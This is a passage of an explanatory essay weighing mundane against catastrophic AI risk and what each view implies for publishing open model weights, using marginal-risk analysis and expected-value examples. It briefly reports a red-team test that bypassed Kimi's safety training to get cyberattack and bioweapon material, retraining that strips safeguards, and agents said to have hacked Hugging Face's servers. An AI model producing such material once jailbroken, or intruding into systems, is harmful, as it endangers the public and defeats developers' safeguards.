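# Mundane and catastrophic views of AI risk, and what each implies for open model release

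## Mundane harm, catastrophic harm and degrees of openness

Some AI developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it through a website or a paid connection. Others publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that it learns in training and that are enough to run it. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, use it and alter it. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about when publishing weights is wise, and much of that disagreement comes from different views about what sort of harm AI is likely to do.

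A person who thinks mainly about fraud would see Kimi, a family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a cheap way to produce large amounts of text. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out that a language model that can correct grammar and translate can also write phishing messages and spam. Banks and mail providers have dealt with that problem before. A person who thinks mainly about weapons would be more concerned by a 2026 test in which Mindgard, a firm that helps organisations defend their AI systems, spent a week getting around the safety training of one version of Kimi. The model then produced material on cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, though the test did not show that this material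 would have helped anyone build a weapon. Both people are right about what the model can be made to do, but they disagree about which use should decide whether Moonshot ought to have published it.

### Three sizes of harm

Mundane harm is familiar, recurring, observable and mostly repairable. Examples include fraud, bias, harassment and fake intimate images. Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or the breakdown of vital systems, whether or not humanity survives. Existential risk is the risk of the most extreme catastrophic harm, which is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses nearly the same definition, taken from Toby Ord, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

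There is no agreed line between mundane and catastrophic harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and still allow recovery. An engineered disease that killed a million people and went no further would not qualify. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a forecasting project that instead uses a series of thresholds, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of humanity. California's law on advanced models sets a threshold far below 10% of the world's population.

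Public argument tends to overlook harms that are worse than mundane but fall short of extinction. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* addresses this gap with the term "crisis risks", for events that could cause panic and deaths without ending civilisation. The writer doubts that AI will end humanity, but considers attempts by military researchers to use it for biological weapons a real danger. A successful attack with such weapons could well be catastrophic in the sense used here, so a person can dismiss extinction and still hold a catastrophic view.

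The mundane view still allows for AI to have large effects. Its best-known statement is AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

### Five properties behind the two labels

People who call a harm mundane usually mean that it is limited, already happening and documented, that a human caused it by misusing a tool, and that the victims can recover. "Catastrophic" suggests the opposite of each. But severity, timing, kind of evidence, cause and recoverability vary separately, and a decision about release can depend on any one of them.

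The severity of an outcome is very little evidence of its probability. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* illustrates this with the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the Trinity test went ahead in 1945. Unless someone has worked out how likely extinction is, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks acceptable.

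People disagree about how near catastrophic harm is. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%, which would make the most extreme harm fairly near. Harford compares this with the output of AI forecasters in the project mentioned above, which put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A reader may distrust both sets of figures, but "catastrophic" still cannot simply be taken to mean "distant".

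The two views seem furthest apart on evidence. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. No such record can exist for extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete proof might arrive too late to be useful, but object that the published probabilities rest on no validated method. A good deal of evidence falls between these extremes. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, which is observed misuse, though any catastrophe is still a projection from it.

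How much withholding a model's weights reduces risk depends on what causes the harm. Grey and Segerie separate misuse (a person sets out to do harm), misalignment (a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with loss of control as the extreme case) and systemic effects that no single actor intends. They treat accidents as making all three worse. Withholding weights keeps a model away from outsiders who would misuse it, but does much less to prevent a developer's own failures. For example, the agents that in 2026 hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, belonged to OpenAI. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that even a flawed and rather stupid system wired into nuclear weapons could kill millions by accident. They think this is more likely than a superintelligence causing the same disaster.

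That leaves recoverability, which depends on who has to recover. A society can recover from a wave of fraud, although a pensioner who lost her savings may not. After an irreversible collapse, nobody could learn from the mistake and install better safeguards, which is why Grey and Segerie hold that existential risks call for prevention in advance.

### Two hard cases

If criminals launch a cyberattack that locks one hospital's records for three days, the cause is familiar, the evidence is plentiful and the hospital reopens, though any deaths in the meantime are irreversible. Most people would call this mundane harm with a grave result. If the same method shut down most of a country's hospitals for a month, the harm would be catastrophic because a vital system would have broken down, even though the cause and technique were the same.

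Whether a cyberattack is mundane or catastrophic depends on how many targets fail together. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets have kept the expected losses from everyday attacks manageable but price rare, very large losses badly. The insurance market Lloyd's, for example, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. Although both are leading sceptics of extinction risk from AI, they think ordinary hacking could lead to catastrophe through a cascading failure of most of the internet. Narayanan was teaching undergraduates about this possibility before AI had any part in it.

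Fake intimate images, even in very large numbers, remain a mundane harm on the definitions used here. Grey and Segerie reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that separates the scope of a harm (one person, a region, the world, later generations) from its severity for each person affected (barely noticeable, endurable, crushing). A million fake images widen the scope enormously, but the harm to each victim, which may be crushing, is the same as if hers were the only picture. No vital system stops working. The case shows that the word "mundane" is a poor guide to what deserves attention. It also casts doubt on the idea that mundane harm is mostly repairable, because copies of an image keep circulating after a court has ruled against its maker.

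If fabricated pictures and recordings become so common that courts, newspapers and voters stop trusting even real ones, the damage would spread from individuals to institutions. It would then be a form of slow social damage, which the labels "mundane" and "catastrophic" describe least well.

### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh built her account around that kind of damage. What she calls the decisive hypothesis treats existential risk from AI as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its potential. The usual illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computing power to make more of them, the computing power makes it better at acquiring everything else, and nothing around it is strong enough to stop it.

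On the accumulative hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from many AI systems rather than a single machine. Each system causes a local disturbance, which spreads along particular links, such as from labour markets into politics or from surveillance into public trust. Where disturbances meet, they make each other worse, and every round leaves institutions less able to correct themselves. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

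Her worked example, called "perfect storm MISTER" (for Manipulation, Insecurity, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation, and Rights infringement), is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots follow, governments busy with their own emergencies fail to coordinate, and regional wars spread. These figures come from a thought experiment and are not forecasts. The trigger, a blackout across three continents, would be a catastrophe in any year, so the scenario gives only limited support to the idea that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society.

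Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim about speed but weighs somewhat against the claim about permanence, since the world economy recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is real and that monitoring should therefore look for early warning signs. However, she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it is hard to know what would count as evidence against the hypothesis.

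*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a third objection, from sociology. It argues that scenarios of this type contain only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out the strikes, bans, protest movements and political conflict that new technologies have regularly provoked. This is slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But when citizens in her account resist surveillance, governments only watch them more closely. Jedlička is right that she makes a large assumption in describing a society that never successfully fights back.

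The general idea is older than the current dispute. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described existential "whimpers" that might take a long time to play out. In their own version, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work people were needed for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that most of the remedy lies downstream, in how societies integrate AI into their economies and whether people can still meet their needs.

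The two hypotheses imply different rules for AI. Kasirzadeh would combine centralised control of decisive risk, modelled on nuclear nonproliferation, with a network of bodies that each monitor one sector for accumulative risk and share their findings. The accumulative hypothesis gives no simple answer on open weights. In the MISTER story, the wide availability of AI helps small laboratories make pathogens, which counts against release, but the concentration of AI in a handful of conglomerates drives inequality to record levels, which counts for it. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, goes further and calls concentrated power the greatest risk.

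### Catastrophe as the standard

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal proposed a simpler approach in November 2026. Both come from debates about environmental risk and disclaim any special knowledge of AI. They argue that the right test of AI safety is catastrophe, not extinction. Their example is a much-discussed 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which examined whether AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but such a war would still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The two writers say that a test such a war can pass is useless for policy.

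Their argument on that point is hard to rebut. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction also wants to prevent a nuclear war, and a standard with catastrophe as its threshold includes extinction as the worst case. But it drops the special weight that believers in existential risk give to outcomes with no recovery. If those outcomes are at all likely, treating them as merely the largest catastrophes understates their importance.

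The essay also claims that the danger comes from people misusing AI and hardly at all from AI acting on its own purposes. This claim is about cause, so a reader can accept catastrophe as the standard and still think loss of control is a likely cause of it. The complaint that the safety debate dwells too much on extinction also fits public argument better than research. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

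### The range from hosted service to full release

The terms "open" and "closed", like "mundane" and "catastrophic", leave out many distinctions. Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, reviewed how developers released generative systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the options on a six-level gradient.

| Level | What people outside the developer receive | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
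| Staged release | Larger versions one after another, with time between them for study | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | A website or chat window that runs on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API access | A programming connection, sometimes with the option of adapting the model | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some other components held back | Meta's OPT-175B |
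| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Staged release is a schedule, and a model can move through it to another level of openness. For example, OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms during that time.

Solaiman also distinguishes public access from gated access, which is limited to people the developer has selected. This choice applies across the levels. Gating a hosted model is now called trusted access. Vetted users can use the model, or its riskier functions, and the developer can revoke their permission. Gating a download is much weaker, because an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague, but it still makes the model somewhat harder to get.

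The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse, since companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish the two. Open source traditionally means that outsiders can inspect and rebuild all of it, and nobody can rebuild a model without its training code and data. With the weights alone, they can still run the model and retrain it for their own purposes. Data and code matter most to a researcher who wants to know why a model is biased, while anyone who wants to put it to a new use, good or bad, needs the weights. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, treat datasets, code and weights as separate components, each of which a developer may release more or less freely.

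### What a developer gives up with the weights

Every exchange with a hosted model passes through the developer, which can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer makes, update the safeguards for everyone at once, suspend a user, or withdraw the model. After Anthropic found the weapons-related misuse of Claude, it banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. These controls are imperfect, since people share passwords and users persuade hosted models to ignore their safety training too, but a developer that notices the problem can respond.

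Moonshot has less control over Kimi, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them on private hardware, where the company sees nothing. It has no account to suspend, and if it publishes an improved version, users can keep the old one. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users weakened safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task. Licence terms do little to make up for this loss of control. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

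Two things soften this. The largest models need expensive hardware, so far more people can download one than can run it. Basdevant and colleagues also argue that safety is more a property of the whole system around a model than of the model itself. A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model can add filters, keep logs and shut the service down, but these precautions apply only to its own copy.

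It is also easier to move along the gradient toward openness than away from it. A developer can host a model for a year, watch what people do with it and then publish the weights, but it cannot recall the copies once the weights are published. A leak can also make the weights public before the developer chooses to release them. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

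## How the size and reversibility of harm change a release decision

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them, so it has to estimate the harm beforehand. Some of that harm would happen anyway. Criminals sent phishing messages before language models existed, and they will continue to even if a company keeps its model private. The developer therefore needs to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

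*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. In threat modelling, an analyst writes down who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what defences already exist. Kapoor and Narayanan, another co-author, have argued that AI is a normal technology, and several other co-authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the procedure does not depend on their views, and one of its two worked examples counts against openness.

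### Six steps, applied to fake intimate images

That example is the making of sexual images of real people without their consent.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and the resources they have. Here they are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this purpose, and an older Telegram bot that relied on simpler techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
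3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them. The older software runs on ordinary devices and has spread too widely for anyone to control.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can retrain an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the retrained version, others need no skill to use it. The makers of closed generators can block such requests, whereas users of open ones easily get round the block. There have already been several real cases with identifiable victims.
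5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop, so keeping them out of people's hands is no longer feasible. Platforms and police can still go after versions that somebody has built for this misuse, and after the images themselves, though anonymous and encrypted channels make the law hard to enforce.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future generators have robust safeguards, people will continue to misuse the old ones, and they can move to smaller platforms when the large ones act.

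Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences look hard to build. A mundane harm can therefore be a strong reason not to publish an image generator. However, withholding one today prevents less harm than it would have in 2021, because people already have older generators on their laptops.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their other example, software that finds security flaws automatically, which both attackers and defenders want. They judged the marginal risk low because free tools for this had existed for years, they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. But they said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the offence-defence balance would not shift dramatically as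 models improved. They wrote this in February 2024, so anyone who cites the result now has to check whether those assumptions still hold.

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Several did not fully assess how much risk open models add. Hazell's study of phishing explained how criminals could use a language model to write personalised emails, but did not examine whether email services' filters would catch them. Musser estimated how much cheaper language models make propaganda to write, but left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts, which is probably the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues, who asked whether open models could give untrained people access to pandemic pathogens, did not compare the models with what is already on the internet, or with a closed model whose safeguards someone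 has bypassed.

An incomplete study may still reach the right conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues chose studies that discussed openness, whether or not those studies set out to compare open models with anything else. Their result shows that evidence of added risk was missing in early 2024, not that the added risk was small.

### How governments and scientists took up the idea

The US government adopted marginal risk a few months later in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden had requested by executive order. NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

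- it is greater when a model's weights are public than when they stay private;
- it is greater for large general-purpose models than for smaller models or for other technologies, such as search engines;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the weights that are already public.

These conditions are stricter than they look. Fake intimate images, the clearest case of added risk in the analysis by Kapoor and colleagues, are made with models much smaller than those NTIA was asked to examine. NTIA listed this among the drawbacks of restricting large models, because such a rule would do nothing to prevent these images.

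NTIA concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of restricting some future models. It reasoned in part that a ban would cut off the research needed to decide whether a ban made sense. But it also recognized that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might appear only after its release.

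Experts agree more about using marginal risk to assess openness than about how large that risk is. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by an international panel of experts, described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure of openness. The panel was more guarded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which called marginal risk "one approach", said that the effects of a release depend heavily on context and are hard to estimate, and warned about small increases in risk that build up over time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats the extra risk from open models, compared with closed ones, as still unclear.

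### Adding up benefits and harms

Kapoor and colleagues did not claim that their six steps could settle a release. The steps cover known kinds of misuse, and leave out dangers that nobody has thought of as well as scenarios in which AI takes over. They also provide no way to set the added risk against the benefits of release or to count the cost of keeping a model private. The simplest way to bring these in is an expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability:

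**expected net value of release = benefit − mundane harm − (added probability of catastrophe × loss)**

Every term compares a world with the release to a world without it. If a model would help defenders more than attackers, the added probability is negative and the last term becomes a benefit.

In an invented example, a release would bring $800 million in benefits and cause $300 million in fraud and other mundane harm, for a net benefit of $500 million before counting any catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the release breaks even when it adds 1 in 20,000 to the probability of that catastrophe. If it adds 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of catastrophe is $1 billion, and the release has an expected net loss of $500 million. If it adds only 1 in 100,000, that cost falls to $100 million, and the release has an expected net gain of $400 million.

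Nobody can measure which side of that line a model falls on. Even if every release carried the same independent risk, it would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000. There are far fewer releases of powerful models than that, and each new model differs from the last.

Much of the disagreement between the two views is about the last term, the expected harm from a catastrophe. Someone who expects mundane harm sets it close to zero and compares the benefits with harms such as fraud, on which banks and police forces have data. An error of 20% in that comparison will seldom matter much, because the developer can learn from it before the next release. Someone who expects a catastrophe thinks the first two terms are small beside the third, so their decision depends almost entirely on a number that cannot be found in any record. These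 two people could therefore agree on every measured fact and still reach opposite decisions about release.

In expected value, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion is also no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. But a large economy could easily absorb the certain loss and might not recover from the larger one, so it is reasonable to pay extra to avoid the larger one, as people do when they insure a house. If the loss includes human extinction, it probably can't be expressed as a sum of money. A developer doing this calculation for itself will tend to undercount the last term, since it would keep much of the benefit but could never pay for a $10 trillion loss.

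### When it pays to wait

Besides publishing a model or never publishing it, a developer can postpone the decision and test the model first. The case for waiting depends heavily on whether the developer could undo a mistake.

In another invented example, a release is worth 1,000, but testing the model first would delay it and lower its value to 950. There is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would cause harm of 5,000, and testing would reveal it. If the developer publishes the weights now, the expected value is 1,000 minus 5% of 5,000, or 750. If it tests first, there is a 95% chance that it finds no flaw and publishes for a value of 950, and a 5% chance that it finds the flaw, keeps the weights and gets nothing. The expected value is then 902.5, so testing first is better.

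Now suppose the hidden harm is only 500. Publishing now yields an average of 975. If the developer tests first and finds the flaw, it will publish anyway, because a model worth 950 with a flaw that does 500 in harm still leaves 450. Waiting therefore yields an average of 925, 50 less than publishing at once. Testing loses 50 and cannot change the decision, so even a perfectly accurate test is worthless for this purpose.

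The result changes again if the model is hosted, because the developer can withdraw it. Suppose the flaw would eventually cause the full 5,000 in harm, but the developer notices it early and withdraws the model after a tenth of that. Launching immediately then yields 950 from the cases without the flaw minus 25 from the cases with it, or 925. That is better than waiting, even though the potential harm is as large as in the first example.

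| Invented case | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, hidden harm of 5,000 | 750 | 902.5 |
| Open weights, hidden harm of 500 | 975 | 925 |
| Hosted model, hidden harm of 5,000, withdrawn after a tenth of it | 925 | 902.5 |

Delaying a release for testing is worthwhile when the harm is large enough that a bad test result would stop the release, and when the developer could not limit that harm afterwards. Both conditions are likely to hold on a catastrophic view of open weights, but the first usually fails on a mundane view, because few developers would abandon a useful model over a somewhat higher rate of spam.

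The case for waiting is also less sensitive to its assumptions than the $10 trillion sum. With a harm of 5,000, waiting is better as long as the probability of a flaw is above about 1.2%, so the developer can overestimate that probability fourfold and still be right to wait. The test needs to catch the flaw only a quarter of the time.

Two other assumptions are more doubtful. The first is that a bad result would stop the release, but a company that has already spent a fortune on the model might release it anyway. The second is that nobody else will publish an equivalent model in the meantime. If a rival does, the delay will not prevent the harm.

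The Chinese company Z.AI did this in August 2026. It announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Z.AI said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It missed its own deadline and published the weights on 28 August. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an example of staged release to follow. According to the framework, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, other users then got hosted access, and the weights came last, once the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, so this is partly a company's description of its own good conduct.

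The benefit of the two-week delay is less clear. Users can strip safeguards out of open weights, and Tse and colleagues say this often takes only a few steps of retraining. The delay was therefore probably more useful for what the testers could learn than for any extra refusals that Z.AI trained into the model.

### Added to what?

Marginal risk is a difference, so it depends on the baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly harm from one kind of crime was 10 before modern AI, 12 with hosted models and 17 with the open models now in circulation, and would be 18 after one more release. The new model adds 8, 6 or 1, depending on which of the first three levels the developer uses as the baseline.

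Tests of gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, show the same effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that because OpenAI could do little after the release, the researchers gave more weight than before to the change relative to existing technology. In a set of outside biology evaluations, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service, but better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. It therefore added some capability to what people could already download, though almost none beyond o3. OpenAI monitored the use of o3, however, so similar ability did not mean similar risk.

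*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI companies' safety policies and finds that they differ over whether they specify a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a fixed historical standard is clear and consistent, but that a company that sticks to it may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

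GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that a company that sees a rival relax its safeguards may conclude that it can relax its own without making the world any less safe. That conclusion would be false for accidents such as bad medical advice, which become more common as more people use carelessly made products. Even where the conclusion is true, one company's decision could lead others to quickly do the same, or standards could slip so gradually that nobody objects.

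The framework by Tse and colleagues has a related weakness, because it compares an open model with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far below them gets lighter treatment. But closed models keep improving, so a model that needed an audit one year could count as far below them the next, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this with fixed "red lines" that no release may cross and lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining.

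The present world, including the open models that nobody can take back, is the right baseline for judging what one more release will change. But comparing a release with that baseline cannot show whether the present world is acceptably safe. As NTIA said, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Reporting results against both a fixed date and the current alternatives makes it much harder for a developer to hide a bad result by choosing a convenient comparison.

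### Ten small steps

A baseline that moves with every release also lets small risks add up. Suppose that a developer may publish any model that adds less than 1 in 5,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and ten companies each publish one that adds 1 in 10,000. Every release follows the rule, but together they add 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion, the added expected loss is $10 billion a year.

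*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, takes this further by arguing that a developer whose next model would add too much risk can split the step into several smaller ones and pass the test each time. It also gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month. Together they raise it by about 10%, and at that pace the risk would more than triple within a year. The international expert panel accepted the general point in 2026. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend has changed what they can safely release.

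However, the risks from different releases do not always simply add up. If ten models can all do the same dangerous thing equally well, the first release adds most of the risk and the other nine add little. Accumulation is a serious worry when each model can do slightly more than the last, as tends to happen when companies compete. Defences can also improve over the same period. Tse and colleagues account for this in their thresholds by making the risk a society can absorb depend on things like its cybersecurity and whether firms that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. Each release also brings benefits, which a limit on total risk alone would ignore.

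The obvious remedy for risk that builds up across releases is to compare each release with what is already available, compare the whole series with a fixed date, and limit the total added risk. But someone would have to divide that limit among competing companies in several countries. The marginal test, which only compares each release with the present, avoids this problem, and that probably explains part of its appeal.

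### Should a tiny probability decide the matter?

Multiplying the loss by a thousand and dividing the probability by a thousand leaves the expected cost unchanged. A loss of $10,000 trillion at 1 in 10 million comes to $1 billion, as in the earlier example. For an event that has never happened, nobody can tell 1 in 10 million from zero, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can use this arithmetic to block any release. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

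But some small probabilities should be taken seriously. Engineers who design dams and reactors plan for events rarer than 1 in 10,000. If a catastrophe would kill 50 million people, raising its probability by 1 in 10,000 adds 5,000 expected deaths. No responsible developer would publish a model that was certain to kill 5,000 people, and it is hard to see why the same expected toll should be acceptable when the deaths are uncertain.

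Nuclear engineers have better numbers than AI forecasters because they can calculate the probability of a reactor failure from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and other engineers can check each part of the calculation. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are usually somebody's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that no one has validated the methods behind these estimates, and their complaint applies most strongly to the smallest ones. We can check from a forecaster's record whether the things she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, but not whether she can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

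Those who fear concentrated power, as Naam does, think that keeping the best models in a few hands could also lead to disaster. If withholding weights adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of that, and publishing them adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an engineered pandemic, the two risks cancel out when the losses are similar. The decision then depends on the difference between two guesses. This is a good reason to distrust any argument, for or against release, that counts a tiny probability of disaster on only one side.

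NTIA took a sensible middle course. It wanted the government to keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones, and to give each risk a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. A small probability is enough to justify monitoring a risk, which is fairly cheap, but the government should not impose a restriction until an indicator crosses its threshold. This approach works for dangers that give some warning, but much less well for those that give none.

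### How much evidence precaution needs

Ben Brooks, a defender of open release, would require confident evidence of harm before governments restrict it. Some people with a catastrophic view would instead require developers to show that a model is safe. On NTIA's account of the evidence in 2024, neither requirement could be met, so the decision would have depended on which side had the burden of proof.

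A better rule is to require more evidence for precautions that do more harm or are harder to reverse. Z.AI's two-week delay did little harm and the company could end it at any time, so a plausible worry was enough to justify it. A permanent legal ban on a class of models would take useful tools away from many people, and NTIA was right to say that restrictions on access should require "significant evidence of risk". Each extension of a delay should also require stronger evidence than the last, or the delay becomes a ban that nobody had to justify.

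Some of the evidence can also come before release. Developers can retrain a model as an attacker would and test what it can then do. Governments can watch hosted models, which usually reach a new capability before open models do. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway", and the expert panel's 2026 report put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year. If criminals find a hosted model useful for a new kind of attack, its developer may see this in the logs months before anyone can download an equivalent model.

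When an open model is the first to reach a capability, its developer can't learn from how earlier closed models with that capability were misused. By Z.AI's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than two leading closed models at finding security flaws, though worse than both at turning those flaws into working attacks. For finding flaws, there was therefore no earlier record of misuse, and the only time left to gather evidence was however long Z.AI chose to delay release.

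## The case for open release if AI is an ordinary technology

Many defenders of open weights think that the chance of a catastrophe is the wrong place to begin. Societies have dealt with powerful general-purpose tools before, they argue, and have usually done better by letting people have them and guarding against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor supply most of this argument. They set it out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology* and returned to it in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Both essays were written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

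1. AI does harm in much the same ways as earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet.
2. The best place to stop a harm is where it occurs, for example in an inbox, a hospital network or a firm that makes DNA, rather than inside the model.
3. Restricting models delays other people's access to the same abilities by a few months at most.
4. Open models bring competition, outside inspection, privacy and better defence.
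5. Developers should therefore be free to publish weights unless someone has strong evidence against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly defend the first three premises. Much of the support for the fourth premise and the conclusion comes from Ben Brooks and an open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published in July 2026.

### Harms with a history

AI can be a normal technology and still do harm. American meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies once neglected safety because workers and customers bore the consequences, and regulation stopped them by making the companies bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same remedy to work for AI, one industry at a time. Their best evidence is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which took more risks and lost its licence. Their example of things going badly is social media, where it was hard to prove that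 a company's product had caused a particular harm and regulators were slow to act. If AI is normal, they think its most important harms will be slow social ones such as inequality, concentrated power and a weakened press.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of this, although he disagrees with them about safety. He notes that more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable to automation.

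However, slow economic change does little to support open release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. An extortionist does not have to do any of this and can use a new model on the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point in their 2026 essay and base their view of misuse on two other claims, that AI need not help attackers more than defenders and that society can strengthen its defences. Someone can therefore agree with them about jobs, as Thompson does, and still oppose publishing a powerful model.

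### Where to stop a phishing email

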